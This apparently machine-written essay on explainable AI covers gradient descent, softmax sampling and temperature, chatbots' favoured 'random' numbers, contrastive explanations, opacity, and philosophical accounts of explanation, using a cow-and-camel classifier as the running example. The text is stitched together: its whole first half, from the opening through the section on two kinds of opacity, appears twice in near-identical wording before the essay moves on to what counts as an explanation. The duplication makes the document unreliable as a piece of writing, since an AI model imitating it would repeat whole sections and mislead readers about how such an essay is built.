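# Explaining the Outputs of Deep Learning Systems, and How Unpredictability Limits Explanation

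## How a learned system produces an output, and what can be asked about it

Deep learning is the method behind most current artificial intelligence, including chatbots and image generators. Engineers write a general-purpose program with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, and a second, much shorter program that adjusts those numbers until the first one does well on examples. They do not write the rules that turn an input into an output, so when the finished system mislabels a photograph or gives a customer strange advice, nobody can point to the line of code responsible. Researchers in a field called explainable AI try to tell people why a system produced a particular output. How well they can do this depends on how the system produces its outputs.

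### Weights, loss and gradient descent

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many small units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds up the results and applies a fixed activation function to the sum. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, gives the standard example of image processing, in which early layers might detect edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers combine these into faces or objects. The network learns these features during training, without engineers specifying them.

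The architecture of a network is the number of its neurons, their arrangement and the activation function. It does not fix the weights, so it describes a family of functions, and training picks one of them. Training requires a measure of error, called the loss function. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, mention the squared loss, $(y - f_w(x))^2$, where $x$ is an input, $y$ is the right answer and $f_w(x)$ is the network's output when its weights are $w$.

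Most training then works by gradient descent. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives how steeply the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. The algorithm moves every weight a small step the other way:

$$w_i^{(n+1)} = w_i^{(n)} - \epsilon \, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_i}$$

Here $w_i^{(n)}$ is the value of weight $i$ after $n$ steps, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on the current example with the current weights, and $\epsilon$ is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step.

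A network with a single weight illustrates the rule. Let $f_w(x) = wx$, start at $w = 1$, and train on one example with $x = 2$ and $y = 6$. The network returns 2, the error is 4 and the loss is 16. The derivative of the loss is $-2x(y - wx) = -16$, so with $\epsilon = 0.05$ the weight increases by 0.8, to 1.8. The network then returns 3.6 and the loss is 5.76. Another step brings the weight to 2.28 and the loss to about 2.07, and further steps bring the weight closer to 3, where the loss is zero. Training a real network adjusts all its weights together in this way, over a vast number of examples. Engineers then test the network on examples kept out of training, and if it does badly they change the settings and start again.

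### From raw text to a chatbot

A language model is a network that predicts the next word in a stretch of text (or, more precisely, the next token, which may be a piece of a word). In pre-training, developers run gradient descent on enormous collections of text, using a loss that is high when the model gives a low probability to the word that actually came next. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has been trained only to continue text.

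Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In instruction tuning, a common type of fine-tuning, the examples are requests paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, a scoring procedure rewards or penalises them, and training makes outputs like the rewarded ones more probable. The score may come from human preferences, or from an automatic check where one exists, as with arithmetic or code. All these stages usually adjust the same weights, and the final weights do not show which stage a given behaviour came from.

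### From scores to a word

A trained language model gives every item in its vocabulary a score (a logit), and a separate decoding step uses the scores to sample one token, according to *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* (2024), a study of simulated coin flips. A setting called temperature rescales the probabilities before sampling.

Take the unfinished sentence "Can you stop the dog from" and pretend that the vocabulary has three words, with invented scores of 2 for "barking", 1 for "walking" and 0 for "crying". The softmax formula converts a score $s_j$ into a probability at temperature $T$:

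$$p_j = \frac{e^{s_j/T}}{\sum_k e^{s_k/T}}$$

| Word | Score | Probability at T = 0.5 | at T = 1 | at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| barking | 2 | 0.867 | 0.665 | 0.506 |
| walking | 1 | 0.117 | 0.245 | 0.307 |
| crying | 0 | 0.016 | 0.090 | 0.186 |

At temperature 1, the computer draws a number between 0 and 1. If the number is below 0.665, the output is "barking"; from there to 0.910 it is "walking", and above that it is "crying". The seed, a number that fixes the random choices, determines the draw, so two people can type the same sentence into the same network and get different words. The system then adds the word to the text and runs the network again to choose the next word, so an unlikely draw early on can change the rest of the paragraph.

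### A single output, a tendency, a capability

Philosophers call the thing that an explanation is meant to explain the explanandum. For AI systems it is easy to pick the wrong one. *A general framework for scientifically inspired explanations in AI* (2020) points out that when a network labels a picture "cat", the explanandum is that the system classified the picture as a cat, which is a different matter from the picture's being one. (Whiskers may explain the second and have nothing to do with the first.)

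Somebody asking about a system's behavior might be asking about a single output, a tendency across many outputs, or a capability, meaning something the system is able to do at all. Random numbers make a good test case because the task is so simple. Suppose somebody asks a chatbot for a random number between 1 and 100 and gets 42.

An explanation of why the system produced 42 this time has to include the prompt, the probabilities the network computed from it, and the random draw from those probabilities. With a different seed, the output might well have been 73.

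A single run can't show why chatbots favour particular numbers. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) computes the probability of every possible answer instead of collecting samples. It finds that instruction-tuned models favour 3 between 1 and 5 in 30 of 33 test conditions, and 7 between 1 and 10 in 28 of 33. Between 1 and 100, the most common favourite is 42, though 73 leads in six conditions and 47 in two. Training is part of the reason. In all 15 usable pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the tuned version spread its answers less evenly.

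The tendency comes from the scores, which depend on the wording of the request, rather than from the sampling step. *B-score* (2025) reports that a model asked for a random digit gave 7 every time in one setting, and that higher temperatures spread the answers only to some extent. In *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025), Coronado-Blázquez raised the temperature as high as 2.0, and one model still answered 7 to all 100 English requests for a number between 1 and 10. At the same temperature, that model answered 7 to only 34 of 100 requests in Japanese.

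The question about the capability is how the model can answer with a whole number in the right range at all. Answers of 42 and 58 demonstrate this capability equally well. Everything in the last two paragraphs could be true and well understood without anyone knowing how the network represents "between 1 and 100". One failure also doesn't show that the capability is missing. Among thousands of calls, Coronado-Blázquez records only one answer outside the 1 to 10 range, a 12 from the model DeepSeek-R1.

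So an answer about one explanandum can leave the others almost unexplained. "Instruction tuning made the distribution less even" is a decent partial explanation of the tendency, but it explains little about this particular 42, since instruction tuning also preceded every 73.

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) models tendencies and capabilities with different mathematics. It gives the example of a system that is able to assign staff to tasks efficiently but does it badly because of a bias about gender or age. The paper treats a capability as a level $\theta$, where higher is always better: the chance of success on a task of difficulty $b$ is $\sigma(a(\theta - b))$, where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 and $a$ sets its steepness. For a tendency, which the paper calls a propensity, it multiplies two such curves, one rising and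 one falling, so that success is likely only when the tendency is within a band. Suppose a system biased towards red must choose the pot with more money. If the red pot holds \$100 and the blue one \$101, even a slight bias makes it choose wrongly. If the blue pot holds \$200, a system with a much stronger bias can still choose correctly. In the paper's tests, estimates of both capability and tendency together predicted language models' success better than either alone, which is some evidence that the two are separate things to explain.

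### Why this and not that

Most why-questions implicitly compare what happened with some alternative. When asked why he robbed banks, Willie Sutton supposedly replied that this was where the money was. His reply explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but not why he robbed anything at all.

A contrastive question states its comparison explicitly, in the form "Why P rather than Q?" Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of what the field could learn from philosophy and psychology, uses the philosopher Peter Lipton's terms, calling P, which happened, the fact and Q, which did not, the foil. Miller's example is "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" The foil might be leaving the door shut, opening the window, or Michael opening the door, and each calls for a different answer. "Because she was hot" explains why she opened the door rather than leaving it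 shut. It doesn't explain why she opened the door rather than turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would be an equally good reason for either.

Lipton also argues, as Miller reports, that contrastive questions are usually easier to answer. A full explanation of why a program labelled an image "beetle" would have to list every feature that mattered, but the animal's six legs may be enough to explain why the label was "beetle" rather than "spider".

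Something similar holds exactly for the softmax formula. Dividing the probability of "barking" by that of "crying" cancels the sum in the denominator and leaves $e^{(2-0)/T}$, which is about 7.4 at temperature 1. Comparing two words at a given temperature therefore requires only the difference between their scores, however many other words the vocabulary contains.

*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) applies this to GPT-2, a small OpenAI language model from 2019, using the same sentence about the dog. One of its methods erases an input word, records how far the score of the actual output drops, and subtracts the drop in the score of the foil. Existing methods without a foil tended to pick out the word immediately before the output, here "from". That explains why the verb ends in "-ing", as verbs after "from" do in English, but not why the verb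 was "barking". With "crying" as the foil, the influential word was "dog", and with "walking" it was "stop". The paper also reports that people given contrastive explanations became better at predicting which of two words the model would choose.

A why-question can also contrast different objects or different times, according to a classification by the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber that Miller cites. In the number case, one could ask "why does this model favour 42 when that one favours 73?" or "why does the tuned model favour 42 when its base version spread its answers more evenly?" Van Bouwel and Weber also deny that every why-question has an implicit foil. Somebody who is merely curious may want the whole causal story, which they consider a legitimate request with no "rather than" in it. Most of the writers Miller surveys disagree. The dispute matters little in practice, because people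 who demand an explanation from a machine have usually just been surprised, and the output they expected serves as the foil.

A system that misidentifies the unspoken foil of a why-question can give a true answer to a different question from the one the person meant, and language models vary in how well they identify it. In *Why Someone Asked "Why"*, Besch and Gerstenberg (2026) gave 200 people 15 short scenes. Some judged what the asker of a why-question had in mind, while others judged what was likely to happen next, what was most similar to the actual event, or what could have happened instead. The choice of foil correlated most strongly with judgments of what could have happened instead (.82), followed by similarity (.62) and prior expectation (.58). Four language models did the same task, in which guessing among the three options per scene would match the most common human choice in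 about 5 scenes. Llama-3.1-70B matched it in 12, GPT-5.2 in 10, Mistral-7B in 6 and Qwen2.5-7B in 5.

### Two kinds of opacity

Usually nobody knows what patterns a large trained network has encoded and relies on when it produces outputs. Stein and Raidl call this prediction opacity. They also describe learning opacity, which means that people do not understand how training produced the network, including how the weights changed over time and why the process sped up, stalled or ended where it did.

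Other writers draw slightly different distinctions, several of which *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) collects. Søgaard distinguishes not knowing why an input led to an output from not knowing why the training data led to the model's weights. Burrell identifies three sources of opacity: scale and complexity, technical illiteracy, and corporate or state secrecy. Secrecy is not the main problem, because a company can end it by publishing its weights, as some do, and the system's outputs remain hard to explain.

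Full access to a model does not fix prediction opacity. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, grants that a network is in one sense fully transparent, because it is a mathematical expression and anyone who has it can compute the output for any input. But the expression generally has no interpretation in terms of what the network is about. Full access to a model that completed the dog sentence would reveal the three scores and every multiplication that led to them, but it would take much more work to find out whether the network was responding to dogs, to the word "stop" or to some accident of its training text. Inspecting the weights one at a time does not help much, because what each weight contributes depends on the numbers it multiplies, and those depend on other weights. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) provides a term for this: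 the weights are open to inspection but not "surveyable", meaning that no person can take them all in.

That same work argues that training is transparent and not mysterious, since students in a first course often write the algorithm themselves. Stein and Raidl accept these facts but dispute the conclusion. Researchers who have the algorithm, settings, data and source code have a complete description of the learning process, yet they typically cannot foresee even its broad character without running it. One of their examples is grokking, which surprised researchers who had all of this information. In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and only much later, often abruptly, begins to do well on new ones.

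I think the two positions are compatible, because one is about the procedure and the other is about what it does when run for a very long time on very many weights.

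## How a learned system produces an output, and what can be asked about it

Deep learning is the method behind most current artificial intelligence, including chatbots and image generators. Engineers write a general-purpose program with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, and a second, much shorter program that adjusts those numbers until the first does well on examples. They do not write the rules by which the finished system turns an input into an output, so when it mislabels a photograph or gives a customer strange advice, nobody can point to the line of code responsible. People still want to know why, and a research field called explainable AI has developed to answer them. How much researchers can explain depends on how the system produces its outputs.

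### Weights, loss and gradient descent

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many small units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron takes numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds the results and passes the sum through a fixed curve called the activation function. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, gives the standard example of image processing, in which early layers might detect edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers combine these into faces or objects. The network learns these features during training, without engineers specifying them.

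A network's architecture is the number of its neurons, their arrangement and the activation function. It does not fix the weights, so it describes a family of possible functions, and training picks one of them. Training requires a measure of error, the loss function. A common choice, which Stein and Raidl (2026) give in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, is the squared loss, $(y - f_w(x))^2$, where $x$ is an input, $y$ is the right answer and $f_w(x)$ is the network's output when its weights are $w$.

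Most training then works by gradient descent. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives how steeply the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. The algorithm moves every weight a small step the other way:

$$w_i^{(n+1)} = w_i^{(n)} - \epsilon \, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_i}$$

Here $w_i^{(n)}$ is the value of weight $i$ after $n$ steps, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on the current example with the current weights, and $\epsilon$ is the learning rate, a small number that sets the step size.

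A network with a single weight, $f_w(x) = wx$, illustrates the rule. Suppose $w$ starts at 1 and the network is trained on one example, with $x = 2$ and $y = 6$. The network returns 2, so the error is 4 and the loss is 16. The derivative of the loss is $-2x(y - wx) = -16$, so with $\epsilon = 0.05$ the weight goes up by 0.8, to 1.8. Now the network returns 3.6 and the loss is 5.76. Another step brings the weight to 2.28 and the loss to about 2.07, and further steps bring the weight closer to 3, where the loss is zero. Training a real network adjusts all its weights together in this way, over a vast number of examples. Engineers then test the network on examples kept out of training, and if it does badly they change the settings and start again.

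### From raw text to a chatbot

A language model is a network that predicts the next word in a text (strictly the next token, which may be only part of a word). In pre-training, developers run gradient descent on enormous collections of text, with a loss that is high when the model gives the actual next word a low probability. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which continues text but does little else reliably.

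Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In instruction tuning, a common form, the examples pair requests with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, a scoring procedure rewards or penalises them, and training makes the rewarded kind more probable. The score may come from human preferences, or from an automatic check where one exists, as for arithmetic or code. All these stages usually adjust the same weights, and nothing in the final weights shows which stage a given behaviour came from.

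### From scores to a word

*Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* (2024), a study of simulated coin flips, describes how a trained language model produces its output. The model gives every item in its vocabulary a score (a logit), and a separate decoding step uses the scores to sample one token. A setting called the temperature rescales the probabilities before sampling.

Take the unfinished sentence "Can you stop the dog from" and pretend that the vocabulary has three words, with invented scores of 2 for "barking", 1 for "walking" and 0 for "crying". The softmax formula converts a score $s_j$ into a probability at temperature $T$:

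$$p_j = \frac{e^{s_j/T}}{\sum_k e^{s_k/T}}$$

| Word | Score | Probability at T = 0.5 | at T = 1 | at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| barking | 2 | 0.867 | 0.665 | 0.506 |
| walking | 1 | 0.117 | 0.245 | 0.307 |
| crying | 0 | 0.016 | 0.090 | 0.186 |

At temperature 1, the computer draws a number between 0 and 1. If the number is below 0.665, the output is "barking"; from there to 0.910, it is "walking"; and above that, it is "crying". The draw depends on the seed, a number that fixes the random choices, so two people can type the same sentence into the same network and get different words. The system then adds the word to the text and runs the network again for the next one, so an unlikely word early on can change the rest of the paragraph.

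### A single output, a tendency, a capability

Philosophers call the thing that an explanation has to explain the explanandum. For AI systems it is easy to pick the wrong one. *A general framework for scientifically inspired explanations in AI* (2020) points out that when a network labels a picture "cat", the explanandum is that the system classified the picture as a cat, which is a different matter from the picture's being one. (Whiskers may explain the second and have nothing to do with the first.)

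Even then, somebody might be asking about a single output, a tendency that runs through many outputs, or a capability, which is something the system is able to do at all. Random numbers make a good test case because the task is trivial. Suppose somebody asks a chatbot for a random number between 1 and 100 and gets 42.

An explanation of why the system output 42 on a particular run has to include the prompt, the probabilities the network computed from it, and the random draw from those probabilities. With a different seed, the output might have been 73.

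A single run cannot explain why chatbots favour particular numbers. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) measures the probability of every possible answer instead of collecting samples. It finds that, in tests of instruction-tuned models, 3 is the favourite between 1 and 5 in 30 of 33 conditions, and 7 is the favourite between 1 and 10 in 28 of 33. Between 1 and 100, the most common favourite is 42, though 73 leads in six conditions and 47 in two. Training is part of the reason. In all 15 usable pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the tuned version spread its answers less evenly.

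The tendency to favor certain answers comes from the model's scores, which depend on the wording of the request, and not from the sampling step. In *B-score* (2025), a model asked for a random digit answered 7 every time in one setting, and higher temperatures only partly spread out the answers. In *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025), Coronado-Blázquez tested temperatures up to 2.0, and even at that temperature one model answered 7 to all 100 English requests for a number between 1 and 10. In Japanese, at the same temperature, 7 came up only 34 times in 100.

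The question about the capability is how the model can answer with a whole number in the right range at all, and 42 and 58 demonstrate that capability equally well. Researchers could explain every lopsided distribution of answers and still not know how the network represents "between 1 and 100". One failure also doesn't show that the capability is missing. Among thousands of calls, for example, Coronado-Blázquez records exactly one answer outside the 1 to 10 range, a 12 from DeepSeek-R1.

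So an answer about one explanandum can leave the others almost entirely unexplained. "Instruction tuning made the distribution less even" is a decent partial explanation of the tendency but a weak explanation of this particular 42, because instruction tuning also came before every 73 that a tuned model returns.

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) mathematically models the difference between a capability and a tendency, which it calls a propensity. In one of its examples, a system is able to assign staff to tasks efficiently but does it badly because of a bias about gender or age. The paper treats a capability as a level $\theta$ such that more is always better. The chance of success on a task of difficulty $b$ is $\sigma(a(\theta - b))$, where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 and $a$ sets its steepness. For a propensity, the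 paper multiplies two such curves, one rising and one falling, so that success is likely only inside a band. Suppose a system biased towards red must choose the pot with more money in it. If the red pot holds 100 dollars and the blue one 101, a slight bias makes it choose wrongly. If the blue pot holds 200, the system can have a much stronger bias and still choose correctly. In the paper's tests, estimates of capability and propensity together predicted the success of language models better than either alone, which is some evidence that the two need separate explanations.

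### Why this and not that

Most why-questions contain an unstated comparison. When Willie Sutton was asked why he robbed banks, he answered that this was where the money was. His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but not why he robbed anything at all.

A contrastive question makes the comparison explicit by taking the form "Why P rather than Q?" Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of what the field could learn from philosophy and psychology, follows the philosopher Peter Lipton in calling P, which happened, the fact and Q, which did not, the foil. In Miller's example, "Why did Elizabeth open the door?", the foil might be leaving the door shut, opening the window, or Michael opening the door, and each calls for a different answer. "Because she was hot" explains why she didn't leave the door shut, but not why she opened it rather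 than turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain that just as well.

According to Miller, Lipton also argued that contrastive questions are generally easier to answer. A full explanation of why a program labelled an image "beetle" would have to list every feature that mattered, but the animal's six legs may be enough to explain why the label was "beetle" rather than "spider".

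In the softmax formula, the difference between two words' scores is enough to determine exactly how much more likely one is than the other at a given temperature. If "barking" scores 2 and "crying" scores 0, dividing the first probability by the second cancels the sum in the denominator and leaves $e^{(2-0)/T}$. This ratio is about 7.4 at temperature 1, however many other words the vocabulary contains.

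Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, apply contrastive explanations to GPT-2, an early language model that is very small by current standards, using the same sentence about the dog. One of their methods erases an input word, measures how far the score of the actual output drops, and subtracts the drop in the foil's score. Existing methods without a foil tended to pick out the word immediately before the output, here "from", which explains why the next verb ends in "-ing" but not why it was "barking". When the foil was "crying", the influential word was "dog", and when it was "walking", the influential word was "stop". They also report that people who saw contrastive explanations became better at predicting which of two words the model would choose.

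A why-question can also contrast different objects, or the same object at different times, according to a classification by Van Bouwel and Weber that Miller cites. In the number case, these contrasts give "why does this model favour 42 when that one favours 73?" and "why does the tuned model favour 42 when its base version spread its answers more evenly?" Van Bouwel and Weber also deny that every why-question has an implicit foil. They think someone who is merely curious can legitimately ask for the whole causal story, without any "rather than". Most writers in the area disagree. The disagreement matters little in practice, because people who demand an explanation from a machine have usually just been surprised, which means they expected a different output.

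A system that misjudges the foil of a why-question, the unspoken alternative the asker has in mind, can give a true answer to a different question. Language models vary in how well they infer the foil. In *Why Someone Asked "Why"*, Besch and Gerstenberg (2026) gave 200 people 15 short scenes. Some judged what the asker had in mind, while others judged what was likely to happen next, what was most similar to the actual event, or what could have happened instead. The choice of foil correlated most strongly with judgments of what could have happened (.82, against .62 for similarity and .58 for prior expectation). Of four language models given the same task, Llama-3.1-70B matched the most common human choice in 12 scenes, GPT-5.2 in 10, Mistral-7B in 6 and Qwen2.5-7B in 5. With three options per scene, guessing would match about 5.

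### Two kinds of opacity

Answering any of these questions well requires knowing what the network responded to, and for a large network usually nobody does. Stein and Raidl use the term prediction opacity for not knowing which patterns a trained network has encoded and relies on when it produces outputs. They also describe learning opacity, a lack of understanding of the training dynamics that produced the network, such as how the weights changed over time and why training sped up, stalled or ended where it did.

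*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) collects several slightly different distinctions from other writers. Søgaard, for example, separates not knowing why an input led to an output from not knowing why the training data led to these weights. The paper also lists Burrell's three sources of opacity: scale and complexity, technical illiteracy, and corporate or state secrecy. If secrecy were the main source, companies could fix the problem by publishing their weights, as some do.

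Full access to a model does not fix prediction opacity. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, grants that a network is in one sense fully transparent, because it is a mathematical expression and anyone who holds it can compute any output from any input. But the expression generally can't be read in terms of the thing the network is about. Someone with full access to the model that completed the dog sentence could see the three scores and every multiplication that led to them, but would need to do a good deal more work to learn whether the network was responding to dogs, to the word "stop" or to some accident of its training text. Inspecting the weights one at a time does not help much either, because what one weight contributes depends on the numbers it multiplies, and those depend on other weights. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024)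 describes the weights as open to inspection but not surveyable, meaning that no person can take them in.

*Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* argues that there is nothing mysterious about how people train these models, because the training procedure is transparent and students in a first course often write the algorithm themselves. Stein and Raidl accept these facts but dispute the conclusion. Researchers who have the algorithm, settings, data and source code have a complete description of the learning process, yet they typically find it very hard to predict even its broad character without running it. One of Stein and Raidl's examples is grokking, where a network first memorises its training examples and only much later, often abruptly, begins to do well on new ones. Full access to the learning process did not lead researchers to expect grokking, and it did not explain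 grokking once it had happened.

The two positions are compatible, since one concerns the procedure and the other concerns what the procedure does over a very long run on a great many weights. Stein and Raidl discuss only supervised training, where each example comes with its correct answer. In reinforcement learning, the model also learns from its own outputs, so the process is probably no easier to follow there. Someone with access to the weights can still experiment by altering part of the network, rerunning it on the same input with the same seed, and seeing whether the output changes.

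## What counts as an explanation of an output

An experiment may show that altering one part of a network changes its output. Philosophers disagree about whether such a result would explain the output, because they disagree about what an explanation has to provide.

### Explanation, description, justification and prediction

An explanation answers a question, usually a why-question, and aims to give some understanding to the person who asked. Sullivan (2022) starts from this common view in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* and adds that an algorithm becomes part of an explanation only when somebody uses it to answer a question.

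A description reports what is there. A full list of a network's weights is a description, and so is a heat map, which colours the parts of a photograph that most influenced the output. Researchers in medical imaging often call the heat map "the explanation". *From Explainable to Explained AI* (Schirris, Marcus and colleagues, 2025) calls it a measurement, and points out that a nineteenth-century viewer who saw mitochondria under a microscope learned nothing about how they supply a cell with energy.

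A justification shows that an output was right or reasonable. If a bank's system refuses loans because of the applicants' ethnicity, that fact explains the refusals but does not justify them. Sullivan notes that writers on machine learning often say "explanation" when they mean justification.

A prediction states an output in advance. Anyone with a copy of a network can predict its outputs by running the copy, and still have no idea why it produces them. Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, makes this point about simulating any agent, but also uses prediction as a check. If the factors that somebody cites really produced an output, they should allow an observer to predict the same output when the same situation comes up again. (Some philosophers go further and hold that explanations and predictions have the same logical form.)

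### The camel and cow classifier

Schirris and colleagues use an imaginary example, which they credit to Arjovsky and colleagues (2019). Developers train an image classifier on photographs of cows in meadows and camels in deserts. It does well on other photographs from the same collection but unexpectedly fails on photographs from elsewhere, because the network ignores the animal and has instead learned to classify meadows and deserts well.

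Now somebody shows it a cow standing on sand, and it returns "camel". Why "camel" rather than "cow"?

The explanation "It sorts deserts from meadows" is a promising start by the three standards that Schirris and colleagues set for a good explanation. People can criticise it by showing the network a camel on grass. It is hard to vary, since replacing "meadow" with "airplane" would make its predictions wrong. And it doesn't depend on the authority of whoever proposed it. Some philosophers would find it complete, while others would want to add different things.

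### Causes found by intervention

Under the philosopher James Woodward's 2003 account of explanation, a factor helps explain an output if intervening on it would change the output. An intervention changes the factor in a way that can affect the output only through that factor. A good explanation therefore shows what would have happened if things had been different.

If an experimenter replaces the sand under the cow with grass, the label changes from "camel" to "cow". If the experimenter instead keeps the sand and replaces the cow with a camel, the label stays "camel". The label depended on the background rather than the animal, so someone who follows Woodward would accept "because it was standing on sand" as an explanation.

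In *Axe the X in XAI*, a critique of the idea that AI systems have scientific explanations, Páez objects that current methods of this kind show how to change an output but not why the change works. They also tend to vary one input while holding the others fixed, as if the inputs were causally independent. In a real photograph, though, sand affects the light on the animal and the colour of its shadow. A cow pasted onto grass may look like nothing in the training set, and the network may be responding to signs of the pasting. "Sand" also combines colour, texture and a flat horizon, and finding out which of them matters takes further interventions.

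Schirris and colleagues tried something similar on a real network that scores tissue images for the risk from colorectal cancer. They slid a small window across the tissue so that a new feature gradually came into view. The existing explanation of the network implied that healthy glands would lower the score, but they raised it. Immune cells should also have lowered it, but did so only in some places. Fat cells mixed with tumour cells should have raised it, and they consistently did, in one case from 6 to 11. These interventions were imperfect, because the window lost tissue on one side as it gained tissue on the other, but they showed that the explanation was at best incomplete.

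### Mechanisms inside the network

A mechanistic explanation identifies the relevant parts of the network and describes, step by step, how they work together to turn the input into the output. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) require such an explanation to be falsifiable, to refer to things that are really in the network, and to leave no gaps in the causal chain.

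For the cow on sand, this would mean finding a pattern of activity that represents desert and following its effect through the later layers to the score for "camel". Researchers have several methods for finding such patterns. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, adapting the work of Harding, give three conditions for saying that a pattern represents something:

- The pattern carries information about deserts, so that one could tell from it whether the picture shows one.
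- The network uses that information, so that removing it makes the network worse at its task.
- The pattern can misrepresent. Copying it from a run on a desert picture into a run on a meadow picture makes the network more likely to treat the meadow as a desert.

Even a complete description of the mechanism would not show that sand is a bad reason for saying "camel", and much of its detail might be irrelevant to the question. In one of Sullivan's examples, a climate model has to compute factorials, which can be programmed in two standard ways. The choice affects how the computer runs, but it isn't needed to explain a climate pattern. Similarly, the location of the desert pattern matters to an engineer who wants to remove it, but hardly matters to the cow's owner. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also restrict their definition to the network itself. For a chatbot, such an explanation covers the probabilities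 of 42 and 73 but not the random draw that follows.

Páez denies that networks contain genuine mechanisms, because numbers, not physical quantities, pass between their units. The chips are physical, but different runs of the same program use different physical elements. This seems to be mostly a dispute about the word "mechanism", because overwriting a number halfway through a run changes the output regardless of which transistors hold it.

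Páez also argues that nobody can verify what the hidden layers contain, since many different settings of the weights would fit the training data equally well. The training data don't determine the weights, but anyone who has the network's file can read them. Páez's stronger point is that the weights are very hard to relate to anything in the picture.

### Beliefs and aims

People rarely explain one another's behaviour by its mechanisms. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguishes three "stances" for predicting how a thing will behave. From the physical stance, one uses the laws of physics and the thing's material make-up. From the design stance, one uses how its parts work together, as shown, for example, in a diagram of a chainsaw. From the intentional stance, one treats it as a rational agent and works out what it would do given its beliefs and desires. Dennett's usual example is a chess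 computer. Calculating the flow of electrons through it would be hopeless, but a player who assumes that it knows the rules and wants to win can expect it to make one of the best few moves.

Zerilli argues that explanations in terms of beliefs and desires are often all that anyone needs to judge a machine's decision, as long as they are brief and let people predict what the system does considerably better than chance. He claims that something in the machine plays the role that beliefs play in predicting people, not that machines literally have beliefs. A network's "beliefs" are its current input and the generalisations it learned in training. Its "desire" is just to do its task, which Zerilli admits is a bit trivial.

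On this account, the network returned "camel" because it took sand as a sign of a camel and the picture contained sand. Zerilli explains a real case the same way. Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) showed that a network trained to tell wolves from huskies relied on snow in the background. Snow doesn't make an animal a wolf, so anyone who hears this reason can see that it is a bad one.

The beliefs can also be simple. Zerilli cites Dressel and Farid's work on a tool that US authorities use to estimate whether offenders will commit further crimes. The tool takes in 137 variables, but Dressel and Farid could predict its scores from two, the offender's age and number of previous convictions.

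Such explanations leave out how the network detects sand and how it stores the generalisation. The intentional stance also does little to reveal what the beliefs are. On the original photographs, we can predict the classifier's answers very well by assuming that it knows what camels look like and wants to name the animal, and equally well by assuming that it relies on sand. The two assumptions predict different answers only for a cow on sand or a camel on grass, so somebody has to test the classifier on such photographs before describing the result in terms of belief.

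### What the user can then do

Páez thinks the search for a definition of explanation in AI is hopeless, and would rather call the field "understandable AI". He treats understanding as an ability that others can test. People understand a system if they can use what they know about it, for instance to say what it would have done with a different input, to repair it or to game it. How much they need to know depends on who they are and what they want to do.

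A wildlife researcher who learns that a classifier distinguishes cows from camels by the background, and so stops trusting its labels on beach photographs, understands the classifier well enough for that job. A developer could use the same explanation to collect pictures of cows on sand and camels on grass for further training. Someone who can repeat the explanation but can't predict what the classifier would return for a cow on a beach has not understood it, even if it is accurate.

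Several popular methods have done badly on tests like this. Páez cites a study by Alqaraawi and colleagues (2020) in which heat maps gave people very little help in predicting a network's output on new images. In another, by van der Waa and colleagues (2021), people who saw examples of how a different input would have changed the system's advice did no better than people who saw no explanation, either at naming the decisive factor or at predicting new advice. Rules helped people name the factor but not predict new advice. Yin and Neubig's participants did become better at predicting GPT-2's choices after seeing contrastive explanations, so results depend on the method and the task. Developers often don't test explanations on users, and only 36 of 117 papers that evaluated explanations based on changed inputs included a user study.

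The result for rules is a little awkward for Páez, because he recommends surrogate models, which are simpler models, such as a short list of rules or a decision tree, that imitate the network. He also cites an earlier study in which decision rules led to better understanding and more trust than changed-input explanations did. He accepts that surrogates are strictly false and asks only that they be "true enough" for the user's purpose.

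A false explanation can therefore pass a purely practical test. Suppose a user thinks that the classifier estimates how hot the scene is and outputs "camel" when it is hot. This user will correctly predict the output for most desert and meadow pictures, and will be right to distrust the output for beach photographs. Páez could count the user's belief as partial understanding, but it is wrong about what the network does.

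### Faithfulness and intelligibility

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what produced the output, and intelligibility is how well its audience can follow it. Because networks are so large, a more faithful explanation is often less intelligible. A record of every multiplication in the run is perfectly faithful but useless to almost everybody, while anyone can follow "because of the sand", even though it leaves out nearly everything that produced the output.

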